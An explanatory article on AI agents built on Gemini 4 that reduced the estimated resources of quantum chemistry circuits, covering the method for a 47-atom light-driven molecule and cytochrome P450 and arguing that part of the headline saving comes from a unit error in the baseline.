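# Gemini 4's improvements to quantum algorithms for chemistry and enzyme modelling

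## What did Google announce, and how is the cost of simulating a molecule counted?

In November 2026 two Google laboratories, Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, reported that teams of AI agents had reduced the computing resources needed to run several well-known quantum algorithms, two of them for chemistry. A quantum algorithm is a procedure for a quantum computer, which processes information in quantum systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits. A quantum circuit is the same procedure written out operation by operation. The agents, built on Google's Gemini 4 model, designed the circuits and used the proof checker Lean to prove that each one performs its task with the stated resources.

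Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) posted *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* on 9 November and its third version on 17 November. Three of them, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), announced the paper on 23 November in the blog post *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*.

The larger of the two chemistry reductions is for C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, a 47-atom molecule modelled on compounds that chemists have proposed for light-driven reactions. Simulating one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of its motion now takes 8.22 times less computation than with the baseline, the best earlier circuit, which the team updated with later published improvements. The second reduction is for cytochrome P450, the enzyme family that breaks down most human medicines. Calculating the energy levels of its short-lived active form, Compound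 I, now takes 2.49 times less computation.

Nobody has run either circuit, because both need an error-corrected quantum computer far larger than any that exists. All of these figures are therefore estimates of the resources a future machine would need.

The paper also reports an 11.8-fold saving on a calculation of how fusion fuel slows fast particles (its "stopping power") and a 290-fold saving on a routine that computes arcsin. For parallel Grover search, in which a quantum computer checks several entries of an unsorted list at once, the agents cut the number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57.

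### Why exact simulation defeats ordinary computers

Quantum mechanics describes a molecule's electrons together, rather than giving each one a separate position that a computer could list. It assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of all the particles, and the squared size of the amplitude gives the probability of finding the particles in that arrangement. Molecules are hard to simulate because there are so many arrangements.

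In the 47-atom simulation, each particle sits on a grid with 256 points along each of three directions, or about 17 million points. Describing one particle therefore takes about 17 million amplitudes, which a laptop handles easily. Two particles need 17 million times 17 million, or about 280 trillion. Three need about 5 × 10²¹. The molecule has 234 particles (47 nuclei and 187 electrons), and the number of amplitudes needed to describe them all has nearly 1,700 digits.

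Chemists can shorten the list by placing electrons in orbitals instead of on grid points. An orbital is a spread-out state with room for two electrons of opposite spin. The model of Compound I has 63 electrons in 58 orbitals. Those orbitals have 116 places, so there are about 4 × 10³³ ways to arrange the electrons. This list is much shorter than the grid's, but still far too long to write down.

(In practice nobody tries to write it down. Classical methods keep a compressed or approximate version of the list, and for many molecules they do very well. One of the best, the density matrix renormalization group or DMRG, copes even with this 58-orbital model. The exponential growth is a fact about exact calculation, and how much it hurts depends on the molecule.)

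Quantum computers reduce the storage needed. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a register of 24 qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2²⁴ strings of zeros and ones. The grid has the same number of points, so 24 qubits can represent one particle, and 234 × 24 = 5,616 qubits can represent the whole molecule. Each extra particle adds 24 qubits, whereas on a classical computer it would make the list about 17 million times longer.

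But measuring the register returns only a single string of zeros and ones and destroys the rest of the stored information. A useful algorithm has to change the amplitudes before the measurement so that this string carries information a chemist wants, and those changes take up nearly all of the computation.

### From a Hamiltonian to a circuit

A molecule's Hamiltonian, written H, describes its physics as an operator, a rule that turns one quantum state into another. H adds up the energy of motion of every particle and the electrical attraction or repulsion between every pair. With 234 particles, there are 27,261 pairs.

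Chemists use H in two ways. The first is to find energies. Applying H to certain states, called eigenstates, only multiplies each one by a number E, which is the energy of that state. The P450 calculation is meant to find these energies. The second is to find how a state changes over time. After a time t, a starting state ψ becomes e^(−iHt)ψ. Simulating the light-driven reaction requires this second use because the motion is of interest there.

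A quantum computer can't simply apply H. Its gates, the elementary operations on one or a few qubits, must all be unitary, which means reversible and leaving the total probability at 1. A Hamiltonian is in general neither. The standard way round this is a block encoding, and it starts by writing H as a weighted sum of operations that are unitary and easy to build:

H = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃ + …

The weights are positive (any minus sign can go into the U), and their sum is the norm, λ. The circuit then works with some ancillas, helper qubits that start in the state 0:

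1. It puts the ancillas into a superposition of the labels 1, 2, 3 and so on, giving label j the amplitude √(wⱼ/λ).
2. It applies Uⱼ to the molecule's register wherever the ancillas hold label j.
3. It undoes the first operation.

In the part of the result where all the ancillas have returned to 0, each label contributes its amplitude twice, once from the first operation and once from the third, so Uⱼ has weight √(wⱼ/λ) × √(wⱼ/λ) = wⱼ/λ. Summing over the labels gives H/λ. The circuit as a whole is unitary, and it contains a copy of the Hamiltonian scaled down by a factor of λ.

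The scaling adds computation, and the norm depends on how the Hamiltonian is written. For example, the one-qubit Hamiltonian H = 3Z + X, where Z flips the sign of the state 1 and X exchanges 0 and 1, has weights that add up to 4, so its norm is 4. But (3Z + X)/√10 is itself a unitary operation, so H can also be written as that single operation with weight √10, which gives a norm of about 3.16. The energies are ±√10 either way. Rewriting a Hamiltonian can therefore lower its norm, though never below the largest absolute value of its energies. The new operation may be harder to build than Z and X.

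### Why the number of steps follows the norm

A walk step applies the block encoding once, then applies a reflection that flips the sign of every ancilla state except all-zeros. The reflection keeps the unwanted part of the result, in which the ancillas did not return to 0, available for later steps.

The useful property of a walk step is that it converts energies into angles. On an eigenstate with energy E it acts as a rotation by an angle φ, where

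cos φ = E/λ.

Each repetition of the step adds to the rotation. Both chemistry circuits consist almost entirely of this step, run tens of thousands of times for the enzyme and millions of times for the light-driven molecule.

For dynamics, the target is to multiply each eigenstate by e^(−iEt), which in terms of the angle is e^(−iλt cos φ). By inserting small adjustable rotations of an extra qubit between the walk steps, a circuit with d steps can produce a function of φ built from frequencies up to d and no higher. The target function oscillates at frequencies up to about λt. With far fewer than λt steps the circuit therefore can't follow it, and once the number of steps passes λt the remaining error drops off very fast. Shirobokov and colleagues quote a standard count for this method, with ε for the permitted error:

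steps ≈ λt + 1.04 × (λt)^(1/3) × (log₂ 1/ε)^(2/3).

With λt = 9 million and an error of one part in a hundred, the second term is about 760 steps. Reducing the error to one part in a thousand raises it to about 1,000. Greater precision therefore adds few steps, and the total depends mostly on the time and the norm.

The real circuits match this closely. One femtosecond is 41.34 atomic units of time, and the baseline circuit for the 47-atom molecule has a norm of about 216,000 hartree, the atomic unit of energy. Their product is 8.93 million, and the baseline takes 8,930,416 steps. The agents' circuit lowers the norm to 80,450 hartree, which gives a product of 3.33 million, and it takes 3,326,847 steps.

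Calculating energies requires a different algorithm, phase estimation, which needs many more operations as the required precision increases. The circuit starts from a state of the molecule and adds a small register of ancilla qubits holding a superposition of counts. For each count n, it applies the walk step n times, which produces a rotation of n times φ. The inverse quantum Fourier transform then turns the resulting pattern into a binary number close to φ. Measuring the register gives that number, and the cosine relation converts it into an energy.

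Two angles that differ by a tiny amount δ take about 1/δ walk steps to tell apart, because the gap between their rotations grows with each step, much as a watch that loses a second a day becomes noticeably slow only after weeks. The block encoding divides all energies by λ, so an energy difference of ε becomes an angle difference of roughly ε/λ. The number of steps therefore grows as λ/ε, and halving the permitted error doubles the length of the run.

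The exact number of steps for the P450 circuits is π × λ_eff/(2ε), where λ_eff is an effective norm, smaller than the norm itself. It is smaller because both the baseline and the new circuit use spectral amplification, which shifts the Hamiltonian so that the low energies chemists care about lie near one end of a cosine. The cosine is nearly flat there, so even a small change in energy corresponds to a fairly large change in angle, which is easy to detect. The baseline has a norm of 97.4 hartree but an effective norm of only 31.2. At the required error ε of one millihartree (a thousandth of a hartree), it needs about 49,000 steps, compared with about 153,000 using the full norm.

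A run of phase estimation gives the approximate energy of one eigenstate. If the starting state is a mixture of eigenstates, the probability of getting each one equals its share of the mixture. A chemist who wants the energy of the ground state, the eigenstate of lowest energy, but can only prepare a state with a quarter of its weight there will need four runs on average to see that energy once. Shirobokov and colleagues count the resources for a single run and leave out the repeated runs and the preparation of the starting state, as earlier estimates for the same molecule did. Their figure for dynamics likewise leaves out preparing the initial state and reading out the result. These omissions apply to both the baseline and the new circuit, so they barely affect the comparison, but getting a chemical answer takes more resources than the published figures include.

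### Logical qubits and T gates

This section has so far assumed perfect qubits, which real machines don't have. *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), Anthropic's account of a similar project at another AI company, reports that today's machines have hundreds to thousands of qubits, too few for many of the algorithms that promise an advantage, and that these qubits are highly sensitive. The new circuit for the 47-atom molecule contains a hundred billion T gates in sequence. For it to finish correctly, errors must be rarer than one in a hundred billion operations, and no hardware without error correction comes near that.

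Error correction closes the gap by spreading the information of one protected qubit, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits and constantly checking them for signs of a fault. All qubit counts for the two chemistry circuits are for logical qubits, so the circuits would need many times more physical qubits. How many more depends on the hardware and the error-correcting code.

The code also changes which gates need the most resources. The family called Clifford gates includes gates that flip a qubit, flip one qubit depending on the state of another, or create an equal superposition of 0 and 1. These gates need almost no extra resources on the kind of machine that the paper assumes, with qubits on a flat grid protected by the surface code, because a control computer can account for them in its own records or merge them into measurements that the machine makes anyway. But an ordinary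 computer can easily simulate circuits made only of Clifford gates, so a quantum computer needs other gates to be useful.

The computation needs at least one gate from outside the Clifford family, usually the T gate, which shifts the phase of the state 1 by 45 degrees. The surface code has no efficient way to apply this gate directly, so the machine prepares a separate qubit in a "magic" state and uses it to perform the gate. Magic states start out noisy, and a dedicated part of the machine, called a factory, has to purify them from many poor copies (distillation) or grow them from small ones (cultivation). Each T gate uses up one magic state, so if the factory delivers them at a fixed rate, the running time is proportional to the number of T gates.

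Many published estimates count Toffoli gates instead. A Toffoli gate flips a third qubit only when the first two are both 1, which makes it the quantum version of AND. The arithmetic inside a walk step consists largely of these gates. Shirobokov and colleagues count each one as four T gates. That figure depends on erasing the result of the AND, once it is no longer needed, with a measurement and some Clifford gates instead of using more T gates to reverse the operation.

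### Qubits times T gates

The paper's measure of cost, Q·T, is the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates. Q is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any one time, including all ancillas. If later gates depend on the result of a measurement made during the computation, T is the count for the outcome that requires the most T gates.

The product is something like the rent on a warehouse, floor space times days. Q stands for the space, and T stands for the time if the factory works at a steady rate. Multiplying them also keeps a design from looking better just because it improves one number at the expense of the other. A designer can nearly always save T gates by using more ancillas, for instance to load many copies of a table of numbers at once, or save a few qubits by erasing intermediate results and recomputing them. The product falls only if one number shrinks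 by a larger factor than the other grows.

For an algorithm built from repeated walk steps, T splits further, and the cost becomes

cost = qubits × walk steps × T gates per step.

(There are also one-time costs, such as preparing certain ancillas at the start. For the 47-atom molecule these amount to 245 T gates out of a hundred billion.)

As an invented example, suppose a circuit uses 1,000 qubits and takes 1,000,000 steps of 10,000 T gates each, for a cost of 10¹³. A better way to write the Hamiltonian halves the norm, which reduces the steps to 500,000 and the cost to 5 × 10¹². Faster arithmetic then cuts each step to 8,000 T gates but needs 100 extra qubits. The cost is now 1,100 × 500,000 × 8,000 = 4.4 × 10¹², lower than at the start by a factor of 2.27. That factor is the product of 2 from the steps, 1.25 from the arithmetic and 0.91 from the extra qubits.

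Because the factors multiply, modest gains in each produce a large gain overall. For the same reason, no single factor means much by itself. If the better way of writing the Hamiltonian had halved the norm but tripled the T gates per step, it would have increased the total number of T gates by half.

The real circuits break down in the same way:

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Walk steps | T gates per step | Q·T |
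|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47-atom molecule, baseline | 6,198 | 8,930,416 | about 90,000 | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ |
| 47-atom molecule, new | 6,033 | 3,326,847 | about 30,200 | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ |
| P450 Compound I, baseline | 481 | about 49,000 | about 46,100 | 1.09 × 10¹² |
| P450 Compound I, new | 333 | 47,487 | about 27,600 | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |

For the 47-atom molecule, the number of qubits barely changes (a factor of 1.03), and the improvement comes from 2.68 times fewer steps and 2.98 times fewer T gates per step. For P450, the number of steps barely changes, and the improvement comes from 1.67 times fewer T gates per step and 1.44 times fewer qubits. The two headline factors therefore reflect different kinds of improvement, which matters when considering what kind of machine would benefit.

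### Where the measure misleads

Qubits and T gates aren't freely exchangeable on a real machine, but Q·T treats them as if they were. A circuit with 10,000 qubits and 10⁸ T gates has the same Q·T as one with 1,000 qubits and 10⁹ T gates, but a machine with 2,000 logical qubits could run only the second, and slowly. Shirobokov and colleagues expect early error-corrected machines to be shorter of qubits than of gates, and they suggest weighting the two differently in future work. By that standard, the 8.22 figure is less impressive, because the new 47-atom circuit needs less than 3% fewer qubits than the old one. A machine too small for the old circuit is almost certainly too small for the new one. The P450 circuit has a smaller headline figure but needs 31% fewer qubits.

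A second difficulty is that the number of T gates measures running time only if the machine performs them at a fixed rate. A machine with many magic-state factories could perform several at once whenever they act on different qubits and don't depend on each other's results. Its running time would instead depend on the T depth, the length of the longest chain of T gates that must run one after another. The extra factories and the routing between them would take up space, but someone designing a circuit for such a machine would still want to minimize qubits times T depth, and might well end up with a different circuit.

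On a surface-code machine, an idle logical qubit takes up as much space as a busy one. Other designs, such as those that use denser codes for storage or allow connections between distant qubits, can store idle qubits in less space. This would matter a good deal for the 47-atom molecule, where 5,616 of the 6,033 qubits only hold the particles' coordinates. On such hardware, the relevant qubit count would be closer to the workspace, meaning the qubits outside the molecule's own register. The workspace fell from 582 to 417 qubits for the 47-atom molecule and from 365 to 217 for P450.

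Shirobokov and colleagues answer most of this in an appendix. They argue that both chemistry circuits use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their baselines, so they improve on the baselines under any resource measure that rises with each count. This is right, and it is a stronger result than a lower Q·T alone, since a circuit could have a lower Q·T while needing twice the qubits.

This argument shows that the cost falls, but not by how much. If only T gates are counted, the cost falls by a factor of 8.0 for the 47-atom molecule and 1.7 for P450, but if only qubits are counted, the factors are 1.03 and 1.44. The argument also doesn't apply to machines that run T gates in parallel, because two circuits with the same number of qubits and T gates can have very different T depths. The paper gives no T depth for either chemistry circuit, so the saving on such a machine is unknown.

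## How was the simulation of a light-driven reaction made eight times cheaper?

*Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computing resources its algorithm would need for five test cases. The largest is the 47-atom molecule, C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, and the others include ammonia reacting with boron trifluoride. Chemists have proposed molecules structured like C₂₃H₂₀N₃O for harvesting sunlight. When such a molecule absorbs light, an electron moves from one part of it to another, and two protons (hydrogen nuclei) also move. Coupling the protons' movement to the electron's should make the electron transfer more efficient.

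The task is to evolve any starting state of the molecule for one femtosecond with an error of at most 0.01. These states include ones that real electrons can't be in, so the task is harder than chemistry requires. The molecule sits in a cubic box 44 ångströms (Å) wide, with 256 grid points along each side, about 0.17 Å apart. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. The nuclei have their own qubits, as the electrons do.

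### Why the nuclei need qubits too

Most quantum chemistry uses the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, which treats the nuclei as fixed when calculating the energy of the electrons. A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and a carbon nucleus about 22,000 times, so the electrons normally finish rearranging before the nuclei have moved far. A chemist can choose positions for the nuclei, work out the energy of the electrons there, and repeat this for other positions to build up an energy surface. The nuclei move over this surface much as a ball rolls over hilly ground. Each electronic state has its own surface, with the ground state at the bottom and the excited states above it.

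The approximation works only while the surfaces stay far apart in energy. The time electrons take to respond to a change is roughly Planck's constant divided by the energy gap. For a gap of 5 electronvolts, that is less than a femtosecond, while the vibration of H₂, one of the fastest molecular vibrations, takes about 8 femtoseconds. But light lifts a molecule into excited states, where the gaps can be much smaller. With a gap of 0.1 electronvolts, the electrons need about 41 femtoseconds, and by then the nuclei have moved. The molecule is then in a superposition of several electronic states, with the nuclei moving differently in each, so a single surface can no longer describe their motion.

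A second problem is that protons are light enough to tunnel through an energy barrier instead of climbing over it, so a method that treats them as classical particles can get the rate of a proton transfer badly wrong.

One remedy is a vibronic model, which keeps several surfaces and fits formulas to them and to the couplings between them. Pocrnic and colleagues object that to build one, a chemist has to know roughly where the nuclei will go. After a molecule absorbs light, its nuclei often move a long way, and fitting the surfaces over such distances takes a great many calculations. Their method uses no surfaces and evolves the nuclei and electrons together under one Hamiltonian.

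*Quantum simulation of real-space dynamics* (2022) repeats an earlier argument that, for reactions with more than four atoms, simulating the nuclei and electrons together on a quantum computer takes less computation than using the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. It also requires little extra programming. In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Simulations of Chemistry in First Quantization* (2021), Su, Berry and colleagues wrote their algorithm for fixed nuclei, but pointed out that moving nuclei add only two terms to the Hamiltonian. Both have the same form as the electrons' terms, with different masses and charges.

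### What the earlier circuit did in each step

In the Hamiltonian, the electrical term for each pair of particles is the product of the two charges divided by the distance r between them. A circuit with separate arithmetic for each of the 27,261 pairs would be enormous. Pocrnic and colleagues build the arithmetic once and bring the particles to it. For the electrical forces, a walk step of their circuit does the following:

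1. It puts two label registers into a superposition of all pairs i and j, with a weight for each pair proportional to the product of the charges.
2. It swaps the coordinates of particles i and j into two fixed slots.
3. It applies the factor 1/r to whatever is in the slots.
4. It swaps the coordinates back and undoes the labels.

The swaps only have to go through the list of particles, so the computation they need grows with the number of particles (234) instead of the number of pairs (27,261). The algorithm uses the same swaps to compute the energy of motion. A quantum Fourier transform turns positions into momenta, which make this energy easy to compute. Because of the swaps, this step needs only two transforms, whereas an earlier algorithm needed six per particle, or 1,404 for this molecule.

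For ammonia and boron trifluoride, the new design needed less than a tenth as many Toffoli gates as the best previous estimate. For C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, Pocrnic and colleagues estimate that simulating one femtosecond takes 2.73 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates on 6,198 logical qubits. At four T gates per Toffoli, the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates (Q·T) is 6.77 × 10¹⁵.

### A shorter run from a better proof

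The baseline is lower than this published figure because two of the same researchers found that their circuit had been running longer than necessary, a finding that had nothing to do with AI.

With τ for the norm times the simulated time, the function of the angle φ that the walk steps have to produce is an infinite sum:

e^(−iτ cos φ) = Σ (−i)ᵏ Jₖ(τ) e^(ikφ), with k running over all whole numbers.

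Taking k walk steps produces the factor e^(ikφ). The coefficients Jₖ(τ), which are Bessel functions, shrink extremely fast once k passes τ, so a circuit can cut the sum off after d steps. A guaranteed limit on the error requires a proof that the omitted part of the sum is small enough.

The proof behind the published estimate needed d to be about e/2 times τ, or 1.36τ. Numerical checks suggested that a d barely above τ would be enough, but nobody had proved this until August, when Pocrnic and Motlagh (2026) did so in *Improved constant factors for qubitized Hamiltonian simulation*, using two old inequalities for Bessel functions (Kapteyn's and Watson's). The factor in front of τ is now so close to 1 that reducing it further would make no practical difference.

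Pocrnic and Motlagh didn't apply their better bound to this molecule, so Shirobokov and colleagues did. It reduces the number of walk steps from 12,136,779 to 8,930,416 without changing the steps themselves, which lowers the resource estimate to 4.98 × 10¹⁵. The estimate for the agents' circuit is 6.06 × 10¹⁴, about 11 times lower than the published figure and 8.22 times lower than this baseline. The 8.22-fold reduction is the fairer figure to quote because the agents had no part in the better bound.

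### Copying coordinates instead of swapping them

Swapping uses 52% of the T gates in a baseline walk step, about 46,800 of 90,000. Half of those gates move the coordinates of particles i and j back to their original slots, which is necessary because the slots hold the only record of where the particles are.

The agents' circuit copies the coordinates of the chosen pair of particles into ancillas and leaves the originals in place. If a particle is in a superposition of positions 5 and 9, copying gives a superposition of "5 and 5" with "9 and 9", not two independent particles, so it doesn't violate the rule against duplicating an unknown quantum state. The electrical force depends only on the positions and doesn't change them, so the copies work as well as the originals.

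When the arithmetic is finished, the circuit removes the copies by measuring whether each copied qubit is in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩ or the state |0⟩ − |1⟩. Measuring whether it is 0 or 1 would reveal where the particles are and destroy the superposition. This measurement reveals nothing about the particles, because both results are equally likely whether the copied bit was 0 or 1. For example, copying a qubit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ gives a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. If the copy is then measured as |0⟩ + |1⟩, the original returns to a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. If it is measured as |0⟩ − |1⟩, the original is left in a|0⟩ − b|1⟩, and the circuit has to flip one sign. Sign flips are Clifford gates, which need almost no extra resources.

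Copying takes 24,194 T gates, about half of what the swaps took in both directions, and clearing the copies takes another 908. The saving comes from clearing the copies instead of swapping back. This produced the largest single drop in the agents' search, 34%, after two teams had worked on the idea. Shirobokov and colleagues credit Su and colleagues with earlier using this method of clearing on copied bits of momentum.

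### Finding 1/r without the big multiplication

The coordinates are whole numbers of grid spacings, so computing r² takes only subtraction, squaring and addition. Getting from r² to 1/r is harder because it would normally need a square root and a division.

Pocrnic and colleagues avoid both by using alternating signs. An ancilla register holds an equal superposition of the whole numbers m from 0 to M − 1. A branch gets the sign +1 if m²r² < M². Otherwise, it gets +1 if m is even and −1 if m is odd. The average sign is then close to 1/r. For example, with r = 4 and M = 16, the branches m = 0, 1, 2 and 3 satisfy the inequality and contribute 4. The other twelve alternate and cancel, so the average is 4/16, or 1/4.

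The error shrinks only as 1/M, so accuracy requires a large M. The published circuit uses M = 2³⁰, about a billion. In every walk step it squares a 30-bit number and multiplies the result by r², and the whole 1/r routine takes about 19,800 T gates.

The agents' circuit replaces this with a table and some comparisons. It divides the range of r² into intervals and approximates 1/r on each one by a cubic polynomial. If x says how far along its interval r² lies, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the polynomial is

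w₀(1−x)³ + 3w₁x(1−x)² + 3w₂x²(1−x) + w₃x³.

This is the Bernstein form of a cubic, and the four numbers w₀ to w₃ come from a table computed in advance. Evaluating the formula directly would take more multiplications, but the factors in front of the w's are also probabilities. If we pick three random numbers between 0 and 1 and count how many are smaller than x, the chance of getting 0 is (1−x)³, the chance of getting 1 is 3x(1−x)², and so on. The polynomial is therefore the average of w over the possible counts, weighted by these probabilities.

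The circuit uses three ancilla registers, each in an equal superposition of fractions between 0 and 1. It compares each register's value with x, counts how many of the three are smaller, and looks up the w for that count. All the branches are present at once, so the circuit doesn't draw anything at random, and the block encoding adds the branches with the right weights.

Take r = 5, so that r² = 25 and the answer should be 0.2. Suppose that one interval runs from r² = 16 to r² = 32. Then x = 9/16, and a cubic that matches the value and slope of 1/r at both ends of the interval gives these numbers:

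| Registers below x | Share of branches | Coefficient w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 32.3% | 0.208 |
| 2 | 41.5% | 0.192 |
| 3 | 17.8% | 0.177 |

The weighted average is about 0.199. The real circuit has 512 coefficients in its table, so it can use narrower intervals and give a much closer approximation. The whole routine takes 3,060 T gates, less than a sixth as many as the method it replaces.

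This trick also has a precedent in probability theory. Shirobokov and colleagues cite work on using a coin with one bias to imitate a coin with another, which is the same problem with coin flips instead of branches.

### Giving each nucleus as many branches as its charge

A carbon nucleus attracts an electron six times as strongly as a hydrogen nucleus at the same distance, so the superposition of labels must give carbon six times the weight. The baseline prepares its weights by alias sampling, which works for any list of numbers. It starts from an equal superposition of labels, looks up a stored probability and a substitute label for each, and swaps in the substitute on the right share of branches. Amplitude amplification then boosts the desired part of the result. Alias sampling and amplitude amplification together take about 22,500 T gates per step.

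Nuclear charges, however, are whole numbers, and in this molecule they are only 1, 6, 7 and 8. The agents' circuit starts from an equal superposition and divides its branches among the nuclei: one to each hydrogen, six to each carbon, seven to each nitrogen and eight to the oxygen. The charges add up to 187, so 187 branches cover all 47 nuclei. Every branch applies the attraction of a single unit of charge, so carbon gets its sixfold pull from having six branches. The circuit can work out which nucleus a branch belongs to with some simple logic on the branch number.

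The circuit treats all its other weights in the same way, and preparing them takes 1,256 T gates in total. This is the largest reduction of any part, a factor of 18, but the technique behind it is the least original. Su and colleagues had already proposed it for fixed nuclei, and *End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (Eklund et al., 2026) proposed it for moving nuclei about eight months before Google's paper. The agents' contribution was to fit it into one circuit with the other changes and prove that the combination works.

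Side by side, the T gates in one walk step are:

| Part of the walk step | Baseline | Agents' circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in the particles' coordinates | about 46,800 | 25,102 |
| Computing 1/r | about 19,800 | 3,060 |
| Preparing the weights | about 22,500 | 1,256 |
| Everything else | about 900 | 774 |
| Total | about 90,000 | 30,192 |

Copying coordinates now accounts for 83% of the T gates in each step. Further optimizing the calculation of 1/r or the weights would save at most a seventh of the T gates, so another large reduction per step would require a better way to access the coordinates of the 234 particles.

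### Where the other factor of 2.7 comes from

The factor of 8.22 is the product of 1.03 from the qubits, 2.98 from the T gates per step and 2.68 from the number of steps. None of the changes described so far explains the last factor, which comes from a fall in the norm from 216,000 to 80,450 hartree. Shirobokov and colleagues explain this fall in an appendix, where they say they evaluate the norm for a box 44 Å wide, "together with potential shifting". They don't say how much each contributes, which matters because shifting is an improvement to the algorithm, while evaluating the norm for the right box is not.

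The published formula makes it possible to separate the two. With L for the width of the box, Pocrnic and colleagues give the norm as

norm = C/(4Δ) + 3π² × 2¹⁴ × K/L², where Δ = L/255 is the grid spacing.

C is the sum of the products of the charges over all pairs of particles, with each pair counted twice. The terms for pairs of nuclei are divided by √8, because two nuclei never come very close together and the circuit can cap their repulsion at a lower value. For this molecule, C is about 116,700. K is the sum of 1/mass over all particles, with mass in units of the electron's mass. It is about 187, almost all of it from the electrons.

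The formula is in atomic units, so L has to be in bohr, the atomic unit of length (0.529 Å). A box of 44 Å is 83.15 bohr wide. With L = 83.15, the electrical part of the norm is about 89,500 hartree and the motion part about 13,100, for a total of about 102,600. The published norm is 216,000, which the formula gives only with L = 44, as if the box were 44 bohr wide.

For the other four reactions in the paper, the formula also gives the published norm when the width in ångströms is entered as if it were in bohr. The boxes may have been meant to be in bohr and mislabelled in the paper, but another of its numbers counts against this. Pocrnic and colleagues say that their cap on nuclear repulsion corresponds to a distance of about 0.49 Å, which should be √8 grid spacings. That distance is 0.488 Å for a box of 44 Å, but would be 0.26 Å for a box of 44 bohr.

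The most likely explanation is therefore a unit error that made the published norm, and so the published estimate of the computation required, about 2.1 times too high. This explanation isn't in either paper. The baseline included the high value because Shirobokov and colleagues used the reported norm unchanged, while they calculated the new circuit's norm for the correct width.

That leaves shifting to account for the drop from 102,600 to 80,450 hartree, a factor of about 1.28. Shifting adds a constant to every energy, which changes nothing that an experiment could detect. In the grid model, 1/r runs from nearly 0 up to a cap of 1/Δ. Subtracting half the cap makes it run from −1/(2Δ) to 1/(2Δ), which halves its largest absolute value and therefore its contribution to the norm. The earlier circuit already did this, which is where half of the 4 in the formula comes from, so the agents' circuit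 must go somewhat further.

The reduction from the published cost therefore breaks down roughly like this:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Tighter bound on the number of steps | 1.36 |
| Norm evaluated for a box of 44 Å | 2.1 |
| Further shifting | 1.28 |
| Fewer T gates per step | 2.98 |
| Fewer qubits | 1.03 |
| Total | about 11 |

Only the last three causes are improvements that the agents made, and together they account for a factor of about 3.9. With the better bound and the right box, the old circuit would take about 4.2 million steps, and its resource estimate would be about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, which is 3.9 times that of the new circuit. This is still a large improvement on a nine-month-old design that its inventors had called highly optimized, but it's less than half of the headline figure, so "eight times cheaper" overstates what the agents did.

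None of this affects the new circuit's resource requirement, 6.06 × 10¹⁴, which Lean checked for the correct box width. The baseline is a rescaled number from a paper, and no proof covers it.

### What an error of 0.01 means

The comparison is unfair to the new circuit in one respect, because the new circuit has to meet a stricter error requirement. A simulation circuit can evolve the molecule incorrectly or leave its ancillas in a state other than 0. The agents' circuit has to keep the combined error from both below 0.01, while the analysis by Pocrnic and colleagues limits only the error in the part of the result where the ancillas return to 0.

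The other error depends on how closely the cut-off sum matches the true function. Pocrnic and colleagues allow a mismatch of 0.01/12.95, or about 0.0008, and the square of the ancilla error can be up to twice that, about 0.0015. Adding the square of 0.01 and taking the square root gives a guaranteed error of at most about 0.041 for the baseline, compared with 0.01 for the new circuit by the same measure.

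Making the baseline equally accurate would hardly change the number of Toffoli gates it needs. Pocrnic and colleagues calculated that making the error a billion times smaller would raise the number for this molecule from 2.73 × 10¹¹ to 4.13 × 10¹¹, or by about half. Making the error four times smaller should add a few percent at most, far too little to offset the factor of 2.1 from the norm.

Both error figures measure how closely a circuit follows the Hamiltonian on the grid, which only approximates the real molecule's Hamiltonian. Pocrnic and colleagues note that this approximation is accurate only if two particles are rarely less than one grid spacing apart, because the model caps the force at shorter distances. Carbon's innermost electrons don't meet this condition. By the paper's formula for such an orbital, an electron has about a three-in-four chance of being within one spacing (0.17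 Å) of the carbon nucleus. These electrons take little part in reactions, and chemists often replace them and the nucleus with a smoother effective charge, called a pseudopotential. Pocrnic and colleagues leave that for future work and expect it to also reduce the number of qubits and the norm. The agents couldn't try it because their specification fixed the Hamiltonian, including the grid.

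## How was the cytochrome P450 calculation made 2.5 times cheaper?

Cytochrome P450 enzymes react with drugs in ways that affect how quickly the body clears them and whether toxic by-products form, and one drug can change how the enzymes process another. *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (Caesura, Cortes and colleagues, 2025) notes that drug designers often treat these enzymes as anti-targets, proteins that a new drug should not interact with. Most of the team work at PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company, or at the drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim.

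The reaction happens at an iron atom in the middle of a flat ring of atoms. The iron and the ring together are called haem. At one point in the reaction cycle, the iron holds a single oxygen atom, and chemists call this form of the enzyme Compound I. It is reactive enough to insert the oxygen into one of the drug's carbon–hydrogen bonds.

Compound I is hard to calculate because it has several electronic states with nearly the same energy. Three of its electrons are unpaired. If all three spins point the same way, the state is a quartet, and if one points against the other two, it is a doublet. The two energies differ by less than a millihartree (mHa), about the thermal energy at body temperature, so both states can take part in reactions. A sextet, with five spins aligned, lies about 75 mHa above the quartet in a DMRG calculation. Compound I's reactivity depends on these states, but density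 functional theory, the usual fast method for molecules of this size, gives different orderings depending on the version used.

### What the circuit has to calculate

Goings, White and colleagues published the model in *Reliably assessing the electronic structure of cytochrome P450 on today's classical computers* (2022) and released its geometry and Hamiltonian. The model treats 63 electrons in 58 orbitals in full, a selection known as active space X, and the remaining electrons only as a fixed background.

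The calculation models only the enzyme's reactive centre, although Shirobokov and colleagues announced their work as a way to improve algorithms for modelling enzymes, among other things. A P450 enzyme is a protein of about 500 amino acids with thousands of atoms, and the calculation leaves out nearly all of those atoms.

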